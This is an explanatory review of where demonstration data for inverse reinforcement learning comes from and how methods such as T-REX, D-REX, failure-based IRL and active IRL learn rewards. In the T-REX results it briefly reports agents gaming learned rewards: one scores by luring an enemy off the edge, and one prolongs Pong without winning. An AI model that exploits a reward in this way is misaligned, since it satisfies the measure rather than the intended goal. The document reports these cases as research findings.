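Teleoperation needs a robot for every operator, so many companies now record workers doing ordinary tasks while wearing head-mounted cameras instead. The industry calls these recordings egocentric data. *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026) describes a sewing worker in a Chinese clothing factory who earns an extra 10 yuan (about $1.50) an hour for wearing the camera. *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future* (Yang) reports wages of $5 to $20 an hour, depending on the region.

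The volumes are far larger than anything recorded on robots. Micro1, a Californian company, receives more than 160,000 hours of household video a month from about 4,000 people in 71 countries, Yang reports. That is more each day than the whole of ABC-130K. City News Service's *Shanghai's Maniformer Surpasses 1 Million Hours of Physical AI Data* reports over a million hours at one Shanghai start-up, and the retailer JD.com plans to collect ten million within two years. New suppliers are still entering the market. Memories.ai, founded by former Meta employees, launched a paid filming platform in November and counts three leading AI labs among its customers, according to Shao (2026), in *In the Race for Robot Training Data*.

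Much of the footage is unusable, but estimates of how much vary widely. Ravi Rajalingam, who runs the annotation company Objectways, told Yang that about half of what contractors submit is usable. Albert Causo, who runs a robotics company in Singapore, argues in The Business Times' *Why the robot data gold rush is on borrowed time* that an hour of raw footage may contain five useful minutes or less. Rajalingam is probably counting all footage good enough to process, while Causo counts only the parts that teach a robot something. He thinks these are few because a camera can show where an object is but not how firmly the worker grips it.

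Processing costs more than filming. An anonymous industry expert quoted in Chen's *Take Ten-Thousand* estimates that an hour of raw footage costs about 100 yuan and a usable hour costs 500 to 700 yuan. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) repeats these figures, but the only source is still that one expert. Chan also gives a range of 500 to 700 yuan for robot training centres, but that is a separate estimate for a different kind of data.

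If half the footage is usable, the raw video for one usable hour costs 200 yuan, and the remaining 300 to 500 yuan pays for steps such as checking, labelling and locating the hands in each frame. If only a twelfth is usable, as Causo suggests, the raw video alone would cost 1,200 yuan, well above the expert's total of 500 to 700 yuan. 易 reports that data collected without a robot sells for 100 to 300 yuan an hour. Sellers at that price are either delivering video with less processing or losing money.

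Variety raises the price further. Some of Rajalingam's customers pay more for video from American homes, where wages can be three times those in India or Vietnam, because Indian kitchens and brooms differ from American ones. Buyers may also specify the lighting, background and movements and demand exclusive rights, so the seller can't spread the cost over several customers. Privacy law also leaves gaps in coverage. DoorDash, the delivery company, pays couriers to film themselves doing chores but, according to Tech Times, excludes California, Colorado, New York City and Seattle, where the law is stricter.

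Press reports of the benefits need checking too. Chen writes that an Nvidia project called EgoScale, which used 20,854 hours of first-person video, increased a robot's chances of folding a shirt by 88%. EconoTimes instead gives 88% as the success rate itself, the highest average reached after one demonstration on the robot. Across all tasks, the average success rate was 54% higher than without the video. The training also included matched human and robot demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't show what video achieves on its own. Alan Fern, a robotics professor at Oregon State University, told the news outlet Rest of World that using such data to prepare robots for any environment is "just very unproven", according to the article on Scroll.in.

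### How much of this data IRL can use

Nearly all of these recordings are for behaviour cloning and related kinds of imitation, not for IRL. The title of the ABC-130K paper names cloning as its purpose. Industry estimates of how much data robots need are about policies that predict actions, so they are not evidence that IRL needs thousands of hours of demonstrations.

The teleoperated recordings in ABC-130K include the joint positions, commands and video that an IRL method takes as input. The dataset also labels each operator with an anonymous identifier, so a learner could fit a separate reward for each person instead of treating different habits as one person's mistakes. But standard IRL also needs a model of the dynamics or practice runs on the robot, and the price of the demonstrations includes neither.

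First-person video fits less well because it shows what happened to the objects but has no robot commands, and a human hand can do things that a gripper can't. A learner might still infer from it that people prefer clean plates and folded shirts, but methods that learn from video have to work around the missing actions.

The way collectors work is a larger problem for reward recovery. Ginger River's *The People Teaching China's Robots to Work* translates a reporter's account of a day spent recording hand movements. The reporter squeezed a toothpaste tube 240 times, each time gripping it with three fingers and tilting it at 45 degrees, as an instruction video required. The reporter observes that nobody squeezes toothpaste like this at home. A policy cloned from such recordings learns the prescribed movement, which may be exactly what the company wants. But an IRL learner that treated the reporter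 as an expert pursuing a goal would infer a preference for three fingers and 45 degrees. JD.com pays people to carry out tasks slowly in imitation shops, and a learner could wrongly infer that they value slowness.

The 240 repetitions can help a policy handle small variations in the movement. But like repeated crossings of layout A, they add almost no information about preferences, because the reporter was following instructions and could not choose between, for example, saving toothpaste and saving time.

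Companies that delete recordings of failed demonstrations save storage but also lose information a learner could use. A dropped cup is a bad example to copy, but if the run is labeled a failure, a learner could infer from it that cups should stay upright.

Estimates of how much data a general-purpose robot would need range from 100 million hours, in Hindustan Times, to "billions of hours", in Yang's interview with an executive at Micro1, which sells such data. These are guesses, because nobody has trained such a robot. For a single task in a fixed setting, a few hundred demonstrations are affordable, and their number isn't the main obstacle. For robots meant to work in any home, the limit is how many different situations the demonstrations cover, since capturing a new home, object or reason for choosing one action over another costs far more than recording the same movement again.

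### Routes and driving

No one has to stage demonstrations of how people choose routes, because people already travel for their own reasons. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* used more than 100,000 miles of GPS traces from Yellow Cab taxis in Pittsburgh to learn drivers' route choices. The drivers made those trips to earn fares.

Ziebart and colleagues described each stretch of road by features such as its type and number of lanes, and learned a weight for each feature. They used these weights to recommend routes that use some of the drivers' tricks for avoiding traffic.

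The method suits records of everyday driving because it doesn't need every driver to choose the best route. An older method, maximum margin planning, looks for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour is clearly better than all the alternatives, and it can fail when noise means that no behaviour is clearly best. Ziebart and colleagues' method still works when a driver takes an unusual route, because it treats that route as an unlikely choice. The weights also apply to every road in the city, so a choice on one side of Pittsburgh provides information about roads on the other.

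A GPS trace leaves out most of what the driver knew. If a driver avoids a bridge because the passenger asked to stop at a shop, the learned reward may wrongly penalize the bridge. Such errors tend to cancel out over many trips unless their cause persists, as when roadworks close a street for the whole recording period.

With enough trips, the estimates become very precise for the conditions that drivers met. The Google Maps project that Rawat and Rust describe used 110 million trips, so the number of trips was clearly not the limit. But if none of the recorded roads charged a toll, no number of trips will show how much extra time a driver would spend to avoid one. A learner could predict the response only by assuming that drivers treat a toll like some other drawback of a route.

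Learning how to drive, rather than where to go, requires recordings of steering, braking and surrounding traffic. Many of these can also come from ordinary journeys, such as the motorway recordings that Arora and Doshi mention. But good drivers seldom get into the situations that matter most for safety. If a certain kind of emergency happens once in a million miles, a collection of 100,000 miles would have about a 10% chance of containing even one example. A fleet would have to record about 300 million miles to collect 300 examples, the number of crossings the wet-room learner needed to estimate one frequency to within 0.05.

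Careful drivers worsen the shortage of emergency demonstrations because they avoid emergencies. A driver who slows down before a blind corner doesn't skid, so the learner doesn't see how to recover from a skid. It would be irresponsible to ask drivers to create such emergencies on public roads, which is one reason to use simulators. Even with millions of ordinary trips, learning is limited by the range of situations they cover.

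### Medicine

Hospitals also record expert decisions as part of normal work, but researchers have even less control over what the records contain. Benac and colleagues estimated missing information using intensive-care data from MIMIC-IV, a public database covering more than 40,000 patients treated at one Boston hospital over more than a decade. They needed adults aged 18 to 80 who had spent at least 24 hours in intensive care and whose average blood pressure had fallen to 65 mmHg or below. That left 1,684 admissions and about 100,000 steps, each recording a patient's condition, the treatment given and the condition afterwards.

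With hourly measurements, the average admission contributes around 60 steps. They all come from the same patient, with the same history and often the same doctors, so they are not 60 independent pieces of evidence. The more cautious count for judging how much we can learn from the data is 1,684.

Recording more information about each patient helps only if that information bears on the treatment decision. Benac and colleagues started with a learner whose only input was the time. Adding measurements that predicted treatment poorly raised its match with the clinicians' actions only from 54.8% to 55.2%, whereas conventional IRL with all the clinical variables reached 63%.

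A close match can also be misleading. Benac and colleagues ran the same test on 500 simulated courses of treatment for a brain tumour. A learner that was given only the month, and nothing about the tumour, matched 88% of the decisions to give or withhold chemotherapy, because the simulated expert treated most patients on a similar schedule. Such a learner would have little basis for treating a patient whose tumour behaved differently.

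New demonstrations can rarely fill these gaps. A robot operator can throw a can outside the bin to demonstrate failure, but a doctor can't give a patient a treatment believed to be worse so that a learner can see what follows. If doctors never give a certain treatment to a certain kind of patient, the records contain the choice but not the outcome they were avoiding. The same situation arises in Komanduru and Honorio's lower bound, where the missing information is about an action the expert never takes. The learner can't practise on patients either. Benac and colleagues had no model of how patients respond to treatment, and their method uses the transitions in the records to enforce consistency between actions and later results only approximately.

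Disagreement between doctors provides some variety. If two doctors treat similar patients differently, the records show the results of both choices. But the learner has to determine whether the doctors differ in their priorities, their beliefs about what works or their information about the patients. Data from a second hospital has the same drawback. Differences in patients and equipment might provide the change of environment that makes a reward identifiable, but Cao and colleagues' method for using such a change assumes that both experts have the same reward.

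The first obstacle is therefore the quality of these records, meaning how completely they describe what the doctors knew. The second is a lack of coverage, which researchers can't ethically fix by asking doctors to demonstrate worse care. For rarer conditions, the number of patients becomes the limit, since even for a common condition a database of 40,000 people yielded only 1,684 admissions.

### Language models

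Text is the largest store of recorded human behaviour. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so in IRL terms the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. The dynamics are simple and fully known, because each new token is added to the end of the text. Practice runs therefore need only computation, whereas a robot has to move and someone has to put the objects back.

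There is no stock of robot recordings comparable to the text available for training language models. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that there are around 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text. GPT-3, an early large language model, trained on about 300 billion tokens. Each passage of text also provides many training examples, since the model can try to predict each token from those before it.

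All of this text is useful for learning to predict text, but most of it is not useful as demonstrations of good answers. Competent advertisements, legal contracts and forum arguments serve different goals. A learner that inferred one reward from all three would face the same problem as with the two wet-room experts, only one of whom minded the water, but on a much larger scale. Published writing also rarely includes the request it answers, so the learner may not know what the writer was trying to do.

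Suitable demonstrations are qualified people's answers to realistic requests. Each one takes an expert time to write and reveals less than its token count suggests. Suppose a doctor writes a 1,000-token reply to a patient with chest pain. Most of the tokens follow from grammar and from what the doctor has already decided to say. The decision to send the patient to hospital may take one sentence, and the reply doesn't show how mild the symptoms would have had to be for the doctor to advise waiting.

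A thousand more replies to the same question would mostly vary the wording. To learn when the doctor's advice changes, the learner needs replies to patients with milder symptoms, other illnesses or no easy way to reach a hospital. Language models have enough text to learn from, but when developers use existing text, its quality is the limit. Once experts write the answers, the limit becomes how well they cover the difficult cases.

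## Learning from imperfect, ranked and failed demonstrations

Qualified experts are scarce in robotics, medicine and writing, but people who do a task badly are easy to find. Their demonstrations can be as informative as perfect ones if the learner also knows something about their faults. Consider three poor crossings of layout A by someone for whom w is 2:

| Crossing | Steps | Wet cells | Total penalty |
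|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 2 | 10 |
| Y | 9 | 1 | 11 |
| Z | 6 | 3 | 12 |

All three are worse than the short route, which costs 8, and the dry route, which costs 7. But suppose the demonstrator also ranks them X, Y, Z from best to worst. Preferring X to Y means 6 + 2w < 9 + w, so w is below 3. Preferring Y to Z means 9 + w < 6 + 3w, so w is above 1.5. A perfect expert had to cross both layout A and layout B to reveal the same range. A robot that plans with any w in this range takes the dry route in layout A and beats all three demonstrations.

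### Learning from rankings

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, applied this idea to video games and simulated robots. Their method, T-REX, trains a neural network to score each observation, and a run's total R(τ) is the sum of its scores. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choices between two options, turns these totals into the probability that run j is better than run i:

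P(j better than i) = exp(R(τⱼ)) / (exp(R(τᵢ)) + exp(R(τⱼ))).

The network learns by minimising the sum of −log P(j better than i) over all pairs in which j ranks higher. The model allows for some wrong rankings, mostly between similar runs, just as a noisily rational expert mostly makes mistakes that lose little reward. For the three crossings, the loss is lowest when w is about 2.4.

Standard IRL looks for a reward under which the demonstrations are nearly optimal, which is the wrong goal when the demonstrations are poor. T-REX requires only that the reward rank the demonstrations in the right order. They can all have a low total reward, so reinforcement learning may still find a policy with a higher total. A ranking is also evidence against a reward that is zero everywhere, because that reward makes every demonstration equally good.

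Twelve ranked demonstrations give only 66 comparisons. T-REX therefore cuts thousands of short clips from the recordings and assumes that a clip from a better run is better. This assumption is sometimes false, but it gives the network enough examples to learn from. T-REX can learn the reward without seeing the demonstrator's actions and without the agent playing the game. It then uses the learned reward to train the agent, which took 50 million frames for each game.

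Brown and colleagues took twelve demonstrations of each game from an agent at different stages of training. They ranked these once by true score and once by the votes of paid online workers who watched pairs of videos.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, workers' ranking | Accuracy of workers' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63% |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88% |
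| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0 | 59% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 3 | 78% |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 80% |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 76% |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80% |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 85% |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games with the true ranking and in five with the workers' ranking. These scores are somewhat inflated, since each is the best of three training runs.

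In Space Invaders, the learned reward was highest for a screen with no aliens left, although no demonstration had got that far. The Q*bert scores are much weaker evidence, because the learned reward predicted scores poorly in that game and the agent earned its points by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge, a trick that no demonstration contained.

Trained on recordings of novice human players, T-REX beat the best novice in three of five games. It scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, where the best novice scored 2,600 points, and less than half the best novice's score in Ms Pacman.

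Even an automatic ranking can be enough. For two simulated robots, Brown and colleagues ordered the demonstrations by when the training agent produced them, assuming that later runs were better. T-REX still beat the best demonstration at every level of quality they tried. Recordings of a person practising might work the same way, though people probably improve less steadily.

### Rankings without a judge

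Ranking demonstrations takes time, and old recordings often come unranked. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) addresses both problems with D-REX, which generates its own rankings. D-REX trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations, then runs it with random actions in a growing share of steps. It ranks the runs on the assumption that noisier ones are worse, and passes the ranking to T-REX.

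D-REX learned to control a simulated running robot, HalfCheetah, from a single 1,000-step demonstration that scored 188, and its policy scored 973. It beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. On Hopper, it scored 2,072 compared with the best demonstration's 1,168, but GAIL scored 2,700 without any ranking.

The same paper gives a condition that guarantees an improvement on the demonstrator:

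best possible total − demonstrator's total > e + 2E / (1 − γ).

E is the largest error in the learned reward for any state, and e is the largest difference between the learned policy's feature expectations and the optimal policy's. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 per state adds 2 points to the right-hand side. Even if e is zero, the guarantee then holds only if the demonstrator's return is more than 2 points below the optimal policy's, so a poor demonstrator is easier to beat than a good one.

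Brown and colleagues also proved that if each comparison cuts the set of possible reward weights at random, seven comparisons are enough to remove 99% of the set. Real comparisons often rule out less. In the wet room, preferring X to Z shows only that w is positive, because the two crossings have the same number of steps.

### When extrapolation fails

Ranking poor demonstrations shows what distinguishes bad runs from worse ones, which may not be what makes a run good. Among weak Pong players, the better ones keep the game going longer. T-REX learned to reward long games, so its policy prolonged play without winning by a clear margin. D-REX also did badly at Pong, scoring −9.5 when the best demonstration had scored 14. Pong was the only game in which D-REX did no better than an agent rewarded only for staying in play.

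The demonstrations also limit what the learner can discover. In the worst HalfCheetah demonstrations, the robot crawled at most 12.5 units. T-REX crawled faster and covered 46.9, but an agent trained on the true reward covered 199. On Ant, a four-legged robot, T-REX covered only 7.3 units after seeing a demonstration that covered 54.6. T-REX also failed on the games Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Ms Pacman. All three involve mazes and several goals at once, which Brown and colleagues suggest is why it failed.

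*Imitating the Imperfect* raises two further objections. Adding noise may not make performance steadily worse in complex tasks, which would give D-REX a wrong ranking. Both methods also fix the reward before the learner starts practising, so the learner may reach states that were not in the reward network's training data and whose scores are unreliable.

A more basic problem is that D-REX may treat a habitual mistake as part of the goal. It can correct random slips because noise makes them more common. But suppose a demonstrator always takes the short route in layout A, although w is 2. If noise pushes the clone off the wet strip, its noisier runs contain fewer wet cells. D-REX ranks noisier runs lower, so it may infer that the demonstrator likes water.

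### Learning from failed attempts

Marking a run as a failure is often easier than ranking it against others. Failures can also show what happens in situations that careful demonstrators avoid, such as a robot getting too close to people.

Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, extended maximum entropy IRL to use both successes and failures. Each feature has two weights, which the reward adds together. One weight changes gradually until the learner's feature totals match those of the successful runs. The other is

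(learner's total − failed runs' total) / λ,

where both totals start from the failed runs' starting positions. If failed runs contain three collisions on average and the learner's contain one, the weight for collisions is −2/λ. This negative weight makes the next policy collide less. The method starts with a large λ, so that failures count for little, and then reduces it. Without this gradual change, the policy tends to swing back and forth.

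Most failed demonstrations are only partly wrong. A robot that bumps into someone may still reach its target, and a learner that avoided everything the robot did would also avoid the target. Shiarlis and colleagues therefore strictly require the learner to resemble the successful demonstrations, but only prefer that it differ from the failed ones.

They tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a target without hitting a moving obstacle. The method did better than ordinary maximum entropy IRL, even when the failed runs also reached the target. Its advantage persisted when they used failures from only five starting positions and increased the number of starting positions for successes from 5 to 2,000. Ordinary IRL learned a reward that was flat around the obstacle, while the new method correctly gave that area a low reward.

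They also collected 47 runs in which an expert drove a real robot towards one person while avoiding another. For safety, they recorded 59 failures in a simulator, with the driver deliberately running into people, following them or standing next to them. The true reward was unknown, so they fitted one reward to the successes and another to the failures, generated new runs from each and tested how well the method did by those rewards. The new method again did better, but this is weaker evidence than watching a trained robot move among people.

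The failed demonstrations in all these tests pursued a clear goal, such as hitting the obstacle. Accidental failures are harder to learn from. If a robot carries a cup correctly for twenty seconds and then drops it, one label for the whole run doesn't show when the mistake happened.

Xie, Li and Zhang's *Learning Virtual Grasp with Failed Demonstrations via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* instead turns failures into inequalities that a reward must satisfy, much like the comparisons between crossings. Wu and Cao's *On-Policy Reinforcement Learning From Failure via Sparse Reward Densification* (2025) rewards an agent for behaving unlike past failures, to guide it in tasks where the ordinary reward is rare. In *Learning from Failures* (2025), a paper about language models, a "failure" is a pair of answers that the learned reward ranks wrongly or can't clearly separate, rather than a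 failed attempt at a task.

### Mixed data and a few trusted examples

Many collections mix good and bad runs without labelling either. If the recordings identify the demonstrators, the learner can estimate a separate reliability β for each person while assuming they all share one reward. More reliable people then have more influence on the result. In layout A with w = 2, a crossing by someone with a β of 1 gives about 20 times as much information about w as a crossing by someone with a β of 0.2, provided the learner knows both β values.

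A high β shows only that a demonstrator is consistent, so someone who always takes the wrong route looks very reliable. Brown and colleagues note that earlier methods for handling unlabelled bad demonstrations needed most of the data to come from experts.

A small trusted set can remove that requirement. Suppose 60 crossings of layout A take the short route and 40 take the dry one. A learner that follows the majority picks the short route, but a couple of crossings known to be good could show that the dry route was right. The trusted set can be small because it only has to identify the better group. The learner then gets the detail from the rest of that group.

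The trusted demonstrations still have to cover the relevant situations. If they are all dry crossings from layout A, a classifier that looks for similar behaviour may reject a correct short crossing in layout B.

Another option is to ask people how confident they are in each demonstration. Cao, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Limited Preference Aided Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations*, point out that people find it hard to give precise and consistent scores. Their method, PAIL, asks for a limited number of comparisons between clips instead and uses the Bradley–Terry model to learn a score. It then gives each demonstration a weight proportional to

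exp(score / T),

where a lower T favours the highest-scoring runs more strongly. Suppose the scores are the true totals in the wet room, and a clumsy expert takes the short route in 27% of crossings. With T = 1, short crossings make up 12% of the reweighted data, and with T = 0.25 they make up less than 1%.

Lowering T too far is risky when the scores contain errors, because a few runs then dominate the data. According to PAIL's theory, a low T reduces the influence of bad runs but also exaggerates accidental differences in score between good ones.

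Reweighting alone can't produce anything better than the best demonstration. For crossings X, Y and Z, it can at best copy X, which has a cost of 10, whereas the ranking led to a route with a cost of 7. PAIL overcomes this limit by adding the learner's own high-scoring practice runs to the demonstrations. With few comparisons, it outperformed the other methods by 73% on average in tests on simulated walking robots.

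Unlike T-REX, PAIL doesn't train the policy directly on the score, because a score learned from so few comparisons may be wrong for unfamiliar behaviour.

### Knowing how much a demonstrator loses

A demonstrator's mistakes are especially informative if the learner knows how much they can reduce performance. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) study a learner that watches one optimal expert and several weaker ones, and knows an upper bound on how far each weaker expert falls short of optimal performance. Their example is a racing team that employs professionals, test drivers and beginners.

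In layout A, the optimal expert's dry crossings show only that w is at least 1.5. Suppose a second person always takes the short route, and the learner knows that this loses at most 1 point compared with the dry route. Then 4 + 2w can't exceed 8, so w is at most 2. No number of perfect crossings in layout A could give this upper limit.

The general result has the same form. With only an optimal expert, the feasible reward set doesn't determine how bad the actions the expert avoids might be. A weaker expert who takes some of those actions, and is known to lose at most a small amount by doing so, limits how bad they can be. The weaker expert adds no information if they behave exactly like the optimal one, or if the bound on their loss is so large that any loss would satisfy it. These bounds also don't reduce the ambiguity from potential shaping.

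Kim and colleagues remove the need for an optimal expert. Suppose that in the wet room, one person always takes the short route in layout A and loses at most 1 point, while another always takes the dry route in layout B and loses at most 2. The first bound means w is at most 2. The second means 10 − (4 + 2w) is at most 2, so w is at least 2. Together, the bounds show that the penalty w is exactly 2, even though neither person ever takes the best route.

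For a general task, let d_k list how often demonstrator k visits each state-action pair, as discounted frequencies that sum to 1, and let ε_k be the bound on that demonstrator's loss. A reward R is allowed if there are numbers v(s) such that

v(s) ≥ R(s, a) + γ · (average of v over the next states), for every state and action,

(1 − γ) · (average of v over starting states) − R · d_k ≤ ε_k, for every demonstrator k.

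The first condition ensures that v is at least the value of the best policy. The second ensures that no demonstrator falls more than ε_k below that level. All the conditions are linear in R and v, so standard software can search for a reward that meets them.

Each new demonstrator adds a condition, so the set of allowed rewards can only shrink or stay the same. It shrinks exactly when some reward still in the set would make the new demonstrator's loss exceed their stated bound. A demonstrator who visits parts of the task that nobody else has shown is particularly useful if their bound is small.

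### Two guarantees and a counterexample

The set may still contain wrong rewards. Kim and colleagues measure the resulting error as the most that the truly optimal policy could lose under any reward left in the set. They prove two limits on this loss, which hold if the bounds are correct.

One limit applies when the demonstrators are collectively close to optimal. If some mixture of them visits state-action pairs with frequencies d, and the optimal policy has frequencies d*, then

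gap ≤ ‖d − d*‖₁ + ε,

where ε is the same mixture of their bounds. For example, someone who chooses the better of two actions 99% of the time has frequencies that differ from the optimal ones by 0.02 in total. With a bound of 0.01, the gap is at most 0.03.

The other guarantee can hold even if every demonstrator is poor, provided that each seriously wrong reward is ruled out by at least one person's behaviour. Suppose that person's loss under a correct reward is within δ of the bound. The wrong reward is ruled out if switching to it raises the optimal policy's total so much more than the demonstrator's that the loss exceeds the bound. When every reward with an error above δ is ruled out this way, the gap is at most δ. The two people in the wet room do this for w, since one rules out every value above 2 and the other every value below 2.

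Maximum entropy IRL can fail where this method succeeds. Suppose one good demonstrator chooses the better of two actions 99% of the time, and many bad ones always choose the worse action. With this method, the good demonstrator's bound of 0.01 keeps the gap below 0.03, however many bad demonstrators there are. Maximum entropy IRL adds up the evidence from everyone. If the learner assigns the good demonstrator a β of 10 and each bad one a β of 1, then 27 bad demonstrators are enough to make it prefer the worse action by at least half the largest possible margin. Improving the good demonstrator doesn't remove this error if there are enough bad ones.

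Their counterexample for ranking methods is less convincing. It has one optimal demonstrator, two mediocre ones and one bad one. The training data rank each of the first three above the bad one, but don't rank the optimal one above the mediocre ones. The T-REX loss then assigns all the reward to the mediocre pair's usual action. If the two missing comparisons are added, the same calculation assigns all the reward to the best action, so the example shows the danger of an incomplete ranking. A stronger objection to rankings is that people with different specialities may have no overall order.

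### Experiments with limited demonstrators

Kim and colleagues tested such specialists on a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals that worked as shortcuts. Each demonstrator recorded 100 runs. In one experiment, the first demonstrator knew one portal, the second knew two, and so on up to all 20. In the other, each demonstrator knew a different single portal. The table shows how much the optimal policy lost under the learned reward, so lower is better.

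| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 | With 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing knowledge | Kim and colleagues | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasing knowledge | Maximum entropy IRL | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Kim and colleagues | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy IRL | 0.564 | 0.550 |

In the second experiment, no demonstrator knew more than a twentieth of the shortcuts, but their combined data nearly recovered a correct reward. The paper left out the ranking method, reporting that it did worse than the other two methods.

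They also trained a small language model to judge solutions to arithmetic problems that required up to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five artificial demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The trained model scored a correct solution above one with a single wrong tool in 64% of cases with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. Maximum entropy IRL averaged 32%, worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

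Those demonstrators' mistakes were unusually easy to recognise. The learner was also given a baseline solution in which every tool was "unknown", and looked for a reward that favoured the demonstrators over this baseline. Human experts more often make plausible mistakes, and a learner has no such baseline to compare them with.

### Can anyone state a correct bound?

The wet-room example recovered the exact value of w because the bounds were exact. In layout A, the short route loses 2w − 3 more points than the dry one. Anyone who knows that this difference is 1 can work out that w is 2 without watching any crossings, so most of the information came from the person who stated the bound.

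More cautious bounds leave a wider range of possible values for w. If the learner knows only that the two people lose at most 2 and 4 points, w can be anywhere from 1 to 2.5. Bounds that are too small are worse, because they can exclude the true value. If someone states 0.5 points for layout A, when the true loss is 1, and 3 points for layout B, the learner concludes that w is between 1.5 and 1.75. This range looks precise but excludes the true value. If the layout B bound had been exactly 2, no value of w would have fitted, and the contradiction would have exposed the mistake.

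A correct bound is most plausible where people already measure the result. A racing team knows how many seconds a test driver loses to a professional. But if the drivers also care about tyre wear and safety, lap times don't give a bound on the whole reward. For household tasks, people can often say which of two runs was better, but few could say by how much.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may be unknown. They suggest starting with mild values and lowering them while monitoring performance on separate test data. This requires a way to judge performance, which may be hard to find when the learner is trying to discover the reward.

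Their experiments set every bound to 0.1, whether a demonstrator knew one portal or all twenty, so they don't test whether people can supply good bounds. On their scale, a reward's values are non-negative and sum to 1 over all state-action pairs, so no policy can lose more than the largest single value. A bound of 0.1 can therefore exclude only rewards that give more than a tenth of the total to one pair. Much of the method's success may come from its rule for choosing among the remaining rewards, which favours the demonstrators over a poor baseline.

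Rankings can make up for cautious bounds. Kim and colleagues' method also accepts comparisons between demonstrators as linear conditions. In the wet room, the cautious bounds left w between 1 and 2.5, so the short route could still be best in layout A. The judgement that crossing Y was better than crossing Z raises the lower limit to 1.5. The robot can then choose the right route in both layouts, although nobody has demonstrated either route correctly or stated an exact loss.

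## Choosing which demonstrations to ask for

A learner that can choose which demonstrations to ask for may need far fewer than one that must work with whatever people give it. Suppose the wet-room learner knows only that w lies between 0 and 8. It can ask a perfect expert to cross any of 15 layouts. Each has two wet cells on the short route, and the dry routes are 1 to 15 steps longer. The expert's choice of route shows whether w is above or below half the number of extra steps, so the layouts test w against 0.5, 1, 1.5 and so on up to 7.5.

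If w is 2.2, the learner can at best determine that w lies between 2 and 2.5, and to do so it must see the two layouts that test those values. A learner that draws a layout at random each time needs about 22 crossings on average to see both. A learner that always splits the remaining range in half tests 4, 2, 3 and 2.5, and finishes after four crossings. A teacher who already knows w can show only the two decisive layouts.

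Researchers call the second approach active IRL and the third machine teaching. An active learner may query the expert's action in a single state, choose where a full run starts, or change the environment.

### Asking about one state

The first active IRL method came from Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009), in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their learner samples many candidate rewards, favouring those that explain the demonstrations well, and works out the policy each one implies. It then asks about the state where these policies disagree most. For each action a in state s, it divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals and counts the share μ(k) of policies whose probability of taking a falls in interval k. The score of a state is the entropy of these shares, averaged over actions:

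score(s) = average over a of [ −Σ μ(k) log μ(k) ].

On a 15 by 15 grid with a reward at one unknown goal cell, this rule matched the accuracy of random questions with about a third of the data. On a 10 by 10 grid where every cell had its own unrelated reward, it had no clear advantage. When there is a single goal, an expert's move in one cell helps locate it and so gives information about the whole grid, but when the rewards are unrelated, an answer in one cell gives little information about the others. Melo and Lopes later based an active method on a general form of the halving strategy in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2013).

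Disagreement between policies can also be a poor guide to what the robot needs to know. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two states. In the first state, one action is worth either 5 or 7 and the other is worth 1, so the better action is already known. In the second, each action is worth either 2 or 3, so the better one is unknown. The entropy rule scores the first state 1.0 and the second 0.86, so it selects the first, where a demonstration can't change what the robot should do. That demonstration could still help someone who wants to learn the reward itself.

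Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead direct queries to where the robot might lose the most. For each starting state, their learner computes how much its best current policy would lose under each sampled reward. It then queries the state with the highest 95th-percentile loss, called value at risk. On a grid with a barrier, random queries needed 3.45 times as many demonstrations as this method to bring the worst loss below 0.01. In another test, where almost any query was informative, the method had a small advantage over random queries.

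The robot can use the same calculation to decide when to stop asking. If the highest value at risk falls below, say, 5% of the best possible total, it needs no more demonstrations for that level of safety. This stopping rule is far more practical than a general formula that requires 19,000 drives, but it is only as reliable as the assumptions behind the sampled rewards, including how often the expert is assumed to make mistakes.

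### Asking for a whole run

People find it awkward to say what they would do in a series of isolated situations. A driver can easily drive for a few minutes in a simulator, but would find it tedious to label hundreds of unrelated snapshots with the right steering angle. Bajgar and colleagues therefore let the learner choose only the starting point and ask for a full run from there.

An earlier rule for full runs, by Kweon and colleagues, starts each demonstration where the expert's actions look least predictable. Bajgar's group built a grid with a "jail" cell that the expert cannot leave. All actions there are equally good, so a noisily rational expert chooses among them at random, and the rule keeps selecting the jail forever even though demonstrations from it provide no information. The value-at-risk rule can also fail, because a large loss from one starting point may come from a decision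 much later in the run, and a demonstration starting there would be more informative.

Their own rule simulates the runs an expert might give from each start, then picks the start whose run should give the most information about whether the robot's planned actions are right, nearly right or wrong. On the grid with the jail, the robot learned the best policy with this rule within ten demonstrations in all 16 trials. With single-state questions on 10 by 10 grids, a version that gave more weight to frequently visited states reached zero loss within 50 questions, while the value-at-risk rule still had some loss. On 8 by 8 grids where runs could start anywhere, the value-at-risk rule did about as well.

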